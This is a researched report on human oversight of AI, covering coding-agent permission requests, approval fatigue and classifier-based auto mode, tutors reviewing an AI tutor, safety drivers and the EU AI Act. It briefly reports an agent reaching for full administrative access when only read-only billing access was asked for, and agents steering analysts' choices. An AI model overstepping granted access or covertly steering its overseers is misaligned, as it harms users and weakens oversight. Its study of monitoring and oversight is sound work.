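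Someone can oversee an AI without being able to do everything it does. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz, partly because anyone can look up the exact wording of a command. They regard finding errors, reading code and understanding the main ideas as more important for checking an AI's work. Trainees should therefore practise without AI the skills they will need to recognise a bad result. A programmer could work out why a program fails before asking the AI for a fix, and a radiation planner could draft enough plans by hand to know what a good one looks like.

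This practice should come at the start of each new skill, not just at the start of a career, since experienced programmers also learned less about Trio when they had AI. Within a task, trainees could try first and then ask the AI to explain what they got wrong. Research on learning supports this order, because people remember an answer better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. An assistant that gives hints by default, together with feedback like that in the fractions experiment, could make this easier without a ban on AI.

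Once trainees can do the basic task, they need practice with an AI that makes mistakes. Trainers should tell them how accurate the AI is, let them make the final decision and then reveal the correct answer. Trainers should also vary the mistakes so that trainees do not learn a single wrong pattern. Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence, and roughly hour-long experiments cannot show how many weeks each stage should take.

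Employers will also have to protect time for practice. The residents Beane studied lost chances to practice because the surgeon could manage without them and letting them operate slowed the surgery down. A trainee whose practice depends on a busy supervisor's goodwill will probably not get enough. An employer could reserve some real cases for trainees to work through without AI and have an experienced colleague check the results before anyone uses them.

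Someone has to supervise the tests. In the first trial run of the Trio experiment, 35 per cent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings in the next run reduced this only to about 25 per cent. The results from the high-school students showed that neither good performance during practice nor trainees' own impressions can replace a test. Trainers should use new cases and repeat the test weeks later, because most of these experiments tested people within minutes of practice. Where possible, they should compare the results with those of trainees who learned without AI.

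Future overseers need to take two versions of the test. In one, they do the task alone. In the other, they check a mix of good AI outputs and outputs with planted errors, including the kinds of error their own system tends to make. A trainee who does well alone but misses the planted errors probably relies on the AI too much and needs more practice at disagreeing with it. One who does badly on both should go back to working without the AI.

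## Software developers who supervise coding agents

Many experienced programmers now spend part of their workday checking code written by AI. A coding agent is a language model connected to a developer's files and tools so it can carry out a programming task in many steps. If a developer asks it to add a search box to a website, it reads the existing code, drafts a plan, edits several files and runs the tests. When a test fails, it changes the code and tries again.

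Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Anthropic used an AI model to read the transcripts and judge who had made each decision. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

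### Chances to step in

Before the agent starts, a developer can set limits, such as a list of files it must never delete. They can then correct its plan, refuse permission for a particular action, interrupt it while it works, or review the finished change. A review can catch faulty code in time, because the code usually does no harm until the team adds it to the product. But a command that deletes a customer database does its damage immediately, so only a limit, a refusal or a very quick interruption can prevent it.

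*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised their agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. Faas and colleagues cite the study as one of the few to look at oversight in people's real jobs.

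The developers put most of their effort into the beginning and end of the work. Some maintained a file of standing instructions for the agent, and many drafted a plan with it before letting it write code. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision and hours later make a different one. Another sometimes wrote the most important piece of code by hand as an example for the agent. The developers also divided work into small pieces they could test separately.

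Few of the developers watched the agent while it worked, because each piece of work was small enough that there was little to watch. Most never looked closely at the agent's account of its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task that took unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through a task often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

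### Permission requests

In principle, permission requests give the developer the closest control. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. Many users also avoid some or all of the requests. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

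A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

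Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier examines each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. In one incident inside Anthropic, the classifier detected that an agent was trying to use a role with full administrative control after an employee had asked for read-only access to billing records.

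Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run for longer, so these results need some caution. The testers worked in an artificial environment, and developers whose own data were at risk might be more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent probably reflects fatigue, but it may also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. At the payroll company Gusto, about one session in ten included at least one block.

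Evidence from real use is weaker but consistent with this. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have given the agent different kinds of work.

In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. In Baum and Laux's terms, this moves the developer from in the loop to on the loop, because most actions now go ahead unless someone or something stops them. The change seems to have removed little protection against dangerous commands, because the developer's approval hardly worked as a safeguard against them.

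### Complacency or a better use of attention

Developers had been giving up step-by-step approval even before the default changed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic figures showing that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching for problems.

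That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if vigilance had not changed, because users who turn off approval requests can no longer object by refusing an action and have to interrupt instead. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. The figures also don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments. The developers in the Microsoft interviews could not have done so reliably, since they rarely watched.

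Giving up approvals makes sense if developers use the freed attention for something more useful, and some evidently do. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does, but users must have read some of the plans to reject so many. There is similar evidence in *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed, 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani similarly suggests asking how much autonomy a task deserves and what verification would justify it.

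Developers who concentrate on the plan still need to form their own view of it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with 50 professional analysts who worked with a coding agent to analyse data and recommend a policy. Each analyst faced four decisions about how to do the analysis, each with two reasonable options. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that would be expected if the agent had no influence.

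Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which the agent was Claude Code. More than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

Neither option was wrong, so this isn't automation bias, and the analysts may have been persuaded by good arguments. But if the agent had made a poor case for a bad option, they might have had no view of their own to compare it with. The result also casts some doubt on the finding that users make 70 per cent of planning decisions, because a user who states a decision in the transcript may have got the idea from the agent earlier.

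### When tasks take days of human work

Even perfectly attentive developers could not approve every step for much longer, because agents' tasks are growing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The agent itself may run for much less or much more time. METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months for leading models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are improving fast at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR put the figure for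 one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours, according to The Decoder. If that figure kept doubling every four months, it would reach 27 hours in about ten months.

These estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), but even half of 27 hours is more than a working day.

If an agent needs 1,000 actions to complete a task that would take a person 27 hours, a developer who spent 20 seconds considering each action would need more than five and a half hours to approve them all. The agent would also stop whenever the developer left the desk. Reviewing only the finished work is quicker, but if a developer can properly review in one hour what a person would write in five, the same task still needs more than five hours of review. Three agents that each finished such a task overnight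 would leave the developer two full working days of review.

At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run overnight and return finished changes for staff to review in the morning. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25 per cent more proposed changes. This may be because the most productive developers were the quickest to adopt it, but either way someone has to review the extra changes.

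The reviewer has to check the work carefully, because a model working at the limit METR measures fails half the time. METR can identify the failures because a computer can check the answers to its tasks, but a developer with an unfinished specification and an old codebase often has no such answer to check against. Because errors are frequent, the reviewer at least avoids the many false alarms in the earlier detection example, where errors were rare.

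The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were already short of time for review in 2025, with much smaller tasks. Each time the agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to read everything again, because it might have changed something else. They had therefore adopted four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They accepted code if it passed the tests.
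- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more information than anyone could read. They also note that developers reviewed more strictly when more was at stake. One approved every line for a large shared system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. The last shortcut is the hardest to defend, because developers skip the check when they are least able to notice an error in other ways. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

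### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this situation will get worse by itself. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence includes the developer interviews, which Passi also worked on.

The argument is that a developer wants to finish a task but must also guard against the agent's mistakes, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Under this load, people fall back on quick judgements and approve out of habit. They also lose practice, like the operators Bainbridge described.

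Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that Bainbridge's machines could not have posed. AI companies often train and evaluate their systems using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. Those agents would then make users even less critical. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever a company treats approval as proof that the work was good.

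They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's; the software asks what assumption an approval rests on |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about actions that need human judgement, and shows related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Employers track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, and plant known errors |
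| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the work without AI and learn to recognise typical errors |
| Workload and scheduling | Staff take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers know the subject, gain nothing from approving and have no output targets that discourage scrutiny |

The evidence for this argument is much stronger on attention than on lasting loss of skill. The testers' falling refusal rate suggests that attention suffers when people face a long series of requests, but that drop happened within a single session and is little evidence of lost skill. As evidence of lasting loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of other work, including the Polish endoscopists and the radiation planners, and on developers' own reports. Nobody has yet measured developers' unaided ability to review code before and after a year with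 agents.

The feedback loop through training is a reasonable prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues give no example of an agent that became worse in this way. If users approve 97 per cent of requests, though, their approvals contain very little information about quality, so a company would be unwise to train on them. Rejected plans and failed tests would be more informative.

The remedies are also mostly untested on coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike designs that make them think harder, and that employers could use records of review behaviour to judge staff. Breaks may not be enough to make manual approval safe, because testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking for approval less often looks more promising, because a developer who sees three important requests a day may read them. An experiment comparing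 less frequent requests with both auto mode and ordinary approvals would help show whether manual approval fails because of its design or because people are unsuited to the task.

### How much tests and AI reviewers can check

The strongest reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people don't need to do most of this checking. A test suite runs the same way at any hour, and an AI reviewer can read every line of a change. One developer interviewed thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and let the AI rewrite it whenever requirements changed.

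Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They accept that better tools are necessary, and their own remedies include automatic checks before human review. But they object to relying on tools alone, because even a good explanation or activity log helps only if the person using it is alert and knowledgeable. They also reject the comparison with search engines, which people learned to use with appropriate caution. A search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas the user of an agent is expected to authorise its actions as they happen.

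The reply is convincing for dangerous commands, where the classifier did far better than people and was not subject to fatigue. But it checked only whether an action was destructive or went beyond what the user had asked for. A change can pass that check and still calculate a customer's tax incorrectly. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Tests can catch the tax error only if someone has thought to test for it. Suppose a shop's software should give a 10 per cent discount on orders of £50 or more, and the agent writes code that gives it only on orders above £50. Tests with orders of £40 and £60 will both pass. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding. A developer can review a page of tests much faster than thousands of lines of code, but has to know what the shop wants.

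A second AI reviewer might notice the missing case. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but agents trained on similar material may share a misunderstanding, as people with the same AI adviser did in Fügener's experiments. An organisation can measure this overlap by planting errors in finished work and counting the ones that only one reviewer catches.

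AI reviewers are probably least reliable on questions whose answers can't be checked. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a software design will be easy to maintain in three years involves similar judgement, although neither of these tasks is code review.

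A sensible division of work would give machines the permission checks, the routine tests and the first review of every change. People would decide what the software should do, review the tests and examine the parts where a mistake would be serious. People would have less to check, but someone would still need to understand the system.

### Knowing one's own code

Developers used to understand their code largely because they had written it. A developer who approves an agent-written payment system in an afternoon may not know why an odd-looking line is there or which other parts depend on it, whereas one who spent a week building it would. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had to spend "quite a bit of time" finding out how agent-written code worked in order to change something as small as a font size. Another pointed out that colleagues make decisions in meetings assuming that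 developers know exactly how their code behaves.

Experienced users share this worry. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 respondents were concerned about losing their understanding of their own codebase, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. The first problem can worsen the second, because people who don't know a system well are less likely to notice when a change breaks an unwritten rule. Developers have always had to maintain other people's code, and an agent can explain a file or draw a diagram of it on request. One developer used such diagrams to see how the parts of a large change fit together, but still depended on the agent to describe its work accurately.

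Anthropic's session data suggest that knowledge of the task matters more than a career in programming, at least for getting code that works. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations succeeded in 34 per cent and people in other occupations in 29 per cent. A session counted as a success only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Expertise in the task made a larger difference. Novices succeeded in 15 per cent of sessions, and users with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19 per cent of cases, and everyone else in 5 to 7 per cent.

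An AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Code that passes its tests may still be insecure or hard to change later. A user who doesn't know what to look for may confirm that a program works when it has a serious fault.

### Junior developers

These novices were not necessarily junior staff, since Anthropic counted a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language as a novice in that session. We can learn even less about beginners from the interviews and the survey, because nearly all the participants had programmed for years before coding agents existed and could draw on their experience of writing and repairing code when they reviewed an agent's work. None of these studies followed junior developers over time or counted how many jobs companies offered them.

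There is still reason for concern about how juniors will learn. New programmers have traditionally started with small repairs, many of which an agent can now do. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. Agents may have produced fewer faults, or users may have given them more work of other kinds. Either way, a junior who only describes a fault and approves the repair misses the practice that seemed to help the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learn.

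A team could reserve some repairs for juniors to do by hand. It could also have a junior review an agent's change before a senior colleague does, and then have the two discuss what each noticed. This would take senior developers' time, and they already have more changes to review than before.

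## University tutors who review an AI's conversations: oversight as a job

A developer who approves an agent's code can usually run the program and see whether it works. Other overseers read what an AI wrote to someone else and report any problems, but may never find out what happened next. Faas and colleagues studied this kind of job for three months at a German university, where eight tutors reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant.

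The 159 students on a statistics course used the assistant every week to work through exercises. Their tutors, who were advanced students themselves, already taught weekly classes and marked homework. Now each tutor also had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors read the conversations afterwards, so they could not stop a bad answer from reaching a student. For the first eight weeks, their feedback could not improve future answers either, because the lecturer wanted to judge its quality first.

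One researcher attended the twelve weekly staff meetings without joining in. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires, the first before they began reviewing, and took part in workshops after six and twelve weeks. In the workshops, each tutor wrote down their experiences, and groups of four then sorted them. None of the researchers helped run the course, which should have made it easier for the tutors to complain.

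### Five qualities of good oversight work

Faas and colleagues judged the job by whether it was stimulating, allowed mastery, gave the tutors autonomy, connected them with other people and was tolerable. These five qualities come from the SMART model of work design, which the psychologists Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight built from decades of research on what makes jobs satisfying. The model describes the features of a job that meet the needs identified by self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others.

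*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* applied the model to oversight after workshops with twelve people who had marked before. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking everything again, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt bored, tired or useless. One participant who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed had a better experience than another who mostly took marks away.

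When the groups designed their own software, two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it encouraged people to go through every answer again. The change makes sense if the job is to find the AI's weaknesses. It also removes an easy way to rubber-stamp marks, though an overseer can still press "finish" without looking at much.

The statistics tutors had more time than these volunteers and did the work as part of a real job. Their experience differed widely between the five qualities:

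| Quality | What the work should offer | What the tutors experienced at first |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | A variety of skills and a worthwhile purpose | Repetitive work with occasional meaningful moments |
| Mastery | An understanding of the AI and the role, and feedback on results | An unclear goal and no visible effect |
| Autonomous | Choice over how and when to do the work | Considerable freedom |
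| Relational | Contact with colleagues and the people affected | Little contact with students or other tutors |
| Tolerable | A manageable load and no conflicting roles | A manageable load, but doubts about whether it was worthwhile |

Tutors called the work "boring", "tedious" and "tiring". They had to read whole conversations, many of which raised the same problems. One tutor, though, described correcting the assistant as "a dopamine hit", and others learned something about explaining statistics or about how language models work. But the tutors found tutoring meaningful because they helped students, and one said that reviewing "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor". As the term went on, they mentioned reviewing less and less in their weekly meetings.

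The same tutor complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Cutting the quota from five conversations to three would have saved time without making the remaining three seem more useful.

The tutors were also unsure what they were trying to achieve. Nobody had decided, for example, whether a good assistant should give a stuck student the next step or let them struggle for longer. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another.

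### Six changes to the software

After the first workshop, the researchers designed six changes and introduced them together in week nine. Five were new features, and the sixth was a revision of the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape all its answers. Based on common themes in the tutors' feedback, they told the assistant to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints.

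| Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations by features such as length | Helped tutors find more interesting ones |
| Peer sharing | Show a conversation to the other tutors, with a comment | Created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Receive comments on one's own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Revised system prompt | Let tutors see their feedback change the assistant | Made the purpose clearer, but happened only once |
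| Student messaging | Write to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding | Allowed more precise corrections but created little connection |
| Save for later | Put a conversation aside | Rarely mattered for planning, but helped one tutor raise cases with colleagues |

The filter was one of the two most popular changes, but if tutors choose the conversations they find most stimulating, faults in dull conversations may go unnoticed. The study did not examine this risk. Some of the volunteers who checked the AI's marks had chosen the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. An organisation could let overseers choose most of their cases and assign the rest at random, so that every kind of conversation has some chance of being reviewed.

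The tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations in private chats, so peer sharing met an existing need. Moving this into the official software also made it easier to protect students' privacy. Messaging did less for the tutors' relationship with students, probably because the students were anonymous and could not reply. Allowing replies would make the work more sociable, but tutors could also learn more about individual students, who might not want that.

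Tutors also suggested reducing repetition by giving a quick thumbs up or down where no comment was needed, or by grouping similar conversations and commenting once on each group. If another AI grouped and summarized the conversations, tutors would read less, but somebody would have to check the summaries for accuracy.

### Where the questionnaires and discussions disagreed

The tutors' ratings often differed from what they said in the workshops. With only eight tutors, small changes in the ratings may mean nothing, and the researchers relied mainly on the discussions. But the questionnaire's wording helps explain some of the differences.

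Tutors complained that reviewing was boring, yet they rated it about as stimulating as tutoring. The three statements on stimulation covered how much thinking the work required, whether its problems lacked an obvious answer and whether it needed a variety of skills, but not whether it was boring. Deciding whether a hint gave away too much could require a lot of thought and still become tedious with repetition.

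Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors between the two workshops and stayed the same for the eighth. In the second workshop, however, all eight still said the effect of their feedback was unclear. The mastery statements covered clear goals and information on the tutor's own performance, which the new inbox provided, but not whether the assistant had improved.

The ratings for relationships moved the other way. Tutors praised peer sharing, but all except one rated the work as equally or less relational than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made the tutors notice how much was still missing. Another possible explanation is that one of the two statements they rated was about whether the work significantly affected other people's lives. A tutor who enjoyed the new contact with colleagues but doubted that the feedback helped students could reasonably give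 a low rating.

Tolerability also fell somewhat, although the tutors talked about it less. The fall may be due to the end of term, when they had their own courses to finish. One of the three statements also concerned doing things that some people accept and others do not, which is close to the tutors' complaint that they had no shared standard.

### What an interface cannot supply

Faas and colleagues conclude that better software could make the work more stimulating and sociable but could not give overseers a sense of impact. They argue that if an overseer's feedback does not visibly change the system or help its users, the fault lies in how the organisation has arranged the oversight.

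The study's finding was almost inevitable, because the tutors' feedback changed nothing for eight weeks. Their doubts were justified, and a screen that told them they were making a difference would have misled them. Their feedback then changed the assistant once, with about three weeks of the study left. This supports a narrow version of the claim, that an interface cannot show an effect that does not exist. The study offers little evidence about how tutors would feel if their feedback changed the assistant every week and the software showed them how.

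*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* recommends showing overseers the effects of their interventions. Someone who asks an AI to mark an exam again can see at once how many more students pass. The effect of a less revealing hint is harder to show, because it may only be that a student understands a later exercise slightly better. The software could at least show a tutor which comments led to a new instruction, and how the assistant answered the same question before and after.

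The small sample weakens this claim less than it weakens the verdicts on individual features, since seven of the eight tutors mentioned the missing sense of impact in the first workshop and all eight did in the second. But they all worked on one course, and no comparison group kept the old software. All six changes arrived together, so only the tutors' comments indicate which ones helped. Reviewing was also a small part of their job, and people who only review may suffer more from the lack of contact, since they have no classes to make up for it.

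A stronger test would separately vary whether the assistant regularly changes in response to tutors' feedback and whether the software shows them the changes. If showing the changes made little difference, being useful would matter more than seeing the results. If tutors felt useful only when they could see the changes, interface design would matter more than Faas and colleagues suggest.

Applying feedback more often would not solve the problem of the missing standard and could make it worse, because tutors who disagree about hints would change the assistant in conflicting ways. Software can show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it, but the teaching team has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that decision. The lecturer therefore had a good reason to hold the feedback back, although doing so for two months left the tutors with little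 reason to keep writing it.

### Safety drivers and the wish to see faults fixed

Safety drivers have a much more dangerous monitoring job, but some of their complaints are similar. They sit in self-driving cars during tests on public roads and take over when the car cannot handle a situation. In *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers in China with six months to five and a half years of experience in the job.

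Drivers were pleased when engineers fixed a fault they had reported, and one described the satisfaction of seeing a problem disappear after a few days. Another had repeatedly reported a mistake the car kept making at the same junction, and concluded that the engineers "don't want to pay much attention to me". Unlike the tutors, who reviewed conversations that were already over, these drivers could change what happened immediately by taking the wheel, but they still wanted the car to improve. This independently supports the idea that overseers care about lasting effects, although the evidence comes from interviews, and Chu and colleagues did not measure whether neglected drivers became less attentive.

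A better fault report would not remove the drivers' other worries. They learned little about the technology, and one said, "You can't learn anything just by staring at this car every day." Many expected the job to disappear once the cars no longer needed them. One wanted the technology to improve enough to make the work easier but not enough to put the driver out of work. An overseer in that position has mixed motives for helping to improve the machine, and so may lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

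Watching a machine live and reviewing an AI's conversations are monotonous in different ways. A live overseer may wait a long time for anything to happen, and Chu and colleagues cite research on Helsinki's automated metro that found the drivers' routine monotonous. The tutors always had something to read, but it was much the same each time. More frequent events would help keep a live overseer alert, while a reviewer needs more varied conversations.

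### When the machine narrows the choice

The tutors were free to decide how to review, which may be one reason they found the work tolerable. Designers who want quicker or more accurate decisions may take such freedom away. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of restricting choice on 274 people who oversaw simulated delivery drones. Each person watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or strong wind, and then chose what the drone should do. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants an AI had disabled all but four, two or one of them.

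People with only one available action made more correct decisions, as expected, since the experimenters made sure that this action was always right. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with at least two options, and the difference grew over the ten emergencies. Two options were enough to make people feel noticeably better, so designers may not need to offer many. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. This is a correlation, and doing well may have made people feel more in control.

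The one-option design would be much worse with an imperfect AI, because even an alert overseer could not save the drone if the AI disabled the right action. The participants were therefore right to feel that their contribution meant little, much as the tutors were.

Over time, people may try to regain their influence in ways nobody intended. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers who entered customers' details into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the details to get the decision they wanted. An employer who looked only at the system's output would think the officers had no discretion, even though some were influencing the decisions through the details they entered.

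### Which tasks AI leaves to people

Companies often promise that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people with the interesting work. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tasks most exposed to AI are the dull ones. They count a task as exposed if AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up, according to an index based on patents.

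They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from their own occupations on 33 statements, such as whether the task made them happy or felt pointless. GPT-4o then played the part of workers in other jobs and rated 10,131 tasks. The researchers compared more exposed with less exposed computer-based tasks and found clear differences on seven of the 33 statements:

| Statement about the task | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed tasks, on a five-point scale |
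|---|---|
| Requires new ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
| Makes the worker happy | +0.13 |
| Leaves freedom in how to do it | +0.11 |
| Makes the worker feel socially supported | −0.11 |
| Builds relationships | −0.15 |
| Requires awareness of others' emotions | −0.21 |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |

These results count against the idea that AI mainly threatens dull work, but the differences are small. A gap of 0.13 is about one-eighth of the step from "neutral" to "agree". The largest positive result, for creativity, disappeared when the researchers used only the human ratings, but the other six results remained. GPT-4o's ratings differed from individual workers' by about 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than the workers differed from each other. Averaging over thousands of tasks largely removes random errors of this size, but it would not correct a consistent tendency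 by GPT-4o to describe certain tasks as enjoyable.

Ranjit and colleagues warn of "mass demoralization", a loss of meaning and ownership in everyday work. Their survey cannot show that this is happening, because it describes tasks before AI changes them. An illustrator who uses AI to resize pictures may enjoy the job more, while one who spends the day correcting AI-generated pictures may enjoy it less, but both would count as exposed on the index. Work that scores low on exposure is not necessarily safe either. Talking a student through a problem is the kind of personal work that scored low, yet the tutors' AI assistant was already doing some of it, and they felt that the assistant had the more meaningful part of the job.

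Removing dull tasks can have drawbacks too. *The New Social Image* (2026) describes research in which AI took over simple "take-a-breather" tasks and left workers with more emotional support to give. They found the work more meaningful but psychologically heavier, and were less satisfied with the emotional support part of it. An employer who sends overseers only the hardest cases might create the same problem. A mixture of routine and difficult work is probably best, since the tutors had too much routine and these workers had too little. The people doing the job are well placed to say what the mixture should be.

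Developers may not guess such preferences correctly. Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers what an AI system for the same tasks should be like. Developers and workers disagreed most over whether it should be polite even if that meant being less than fully honest. Developers leaned towards politeness and workers towards plain speaking, most strongly in production and engineering, where a vague answer can waste materials or damage a structure. Ranjit and colleagues recommend that workers or their unions have a say in which tasks a company gives to AI, because managers and suppliers usually decide this before workers can object.

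## What the law asks of the human overseer

The university that employed the statistics tutors could decide what their reviewing was for and whether their feedback counted, but some organisations in the European Union will soon have less freedom to make such decisions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as ranking job applicants or assigning tasks to workers based on their behaviour. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, as detection software for colonoscopies normally is. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it writes code.

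The law places the oversight duties on organisations, not on the person who oversees the system. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, has to make oversight possible. The deployer, which uses the system, has to appoint suitable people to oversee it.

### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

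She must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. She might need to know, for example, that the developers tested it on applications for office jobs and that it may misjudge lorry drivers. She would also need to see results across many applicants, because if a fault lowers the score of everyone from one college, each of them looks like an ordinary weak candidate when viewed alone. Allegheny's hotline workers often made up for the fault in their risk tool without discovering it.

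The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. Awareness is a weak remedy, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider might try to meet this duty with an on-screen warning, but that would probably change little. Article 14 does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.

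The recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly. If an applicant scores 72, the recruiter needs to know whether that is a 72% chance of doing well in the job, a position relative to other applicants, or a number with no fixed meaning.

In any particular situation, she must be able to decide not to use the software, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, she could interview someone it ranked 200th. But Article 14 does not limit how much paperwork an override may require or how much her manager may hold it against her.

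Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system or bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. This is easy with ranking software, because she can read the applications herself. It is much harder with a moving machine or one that is treating a patient, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

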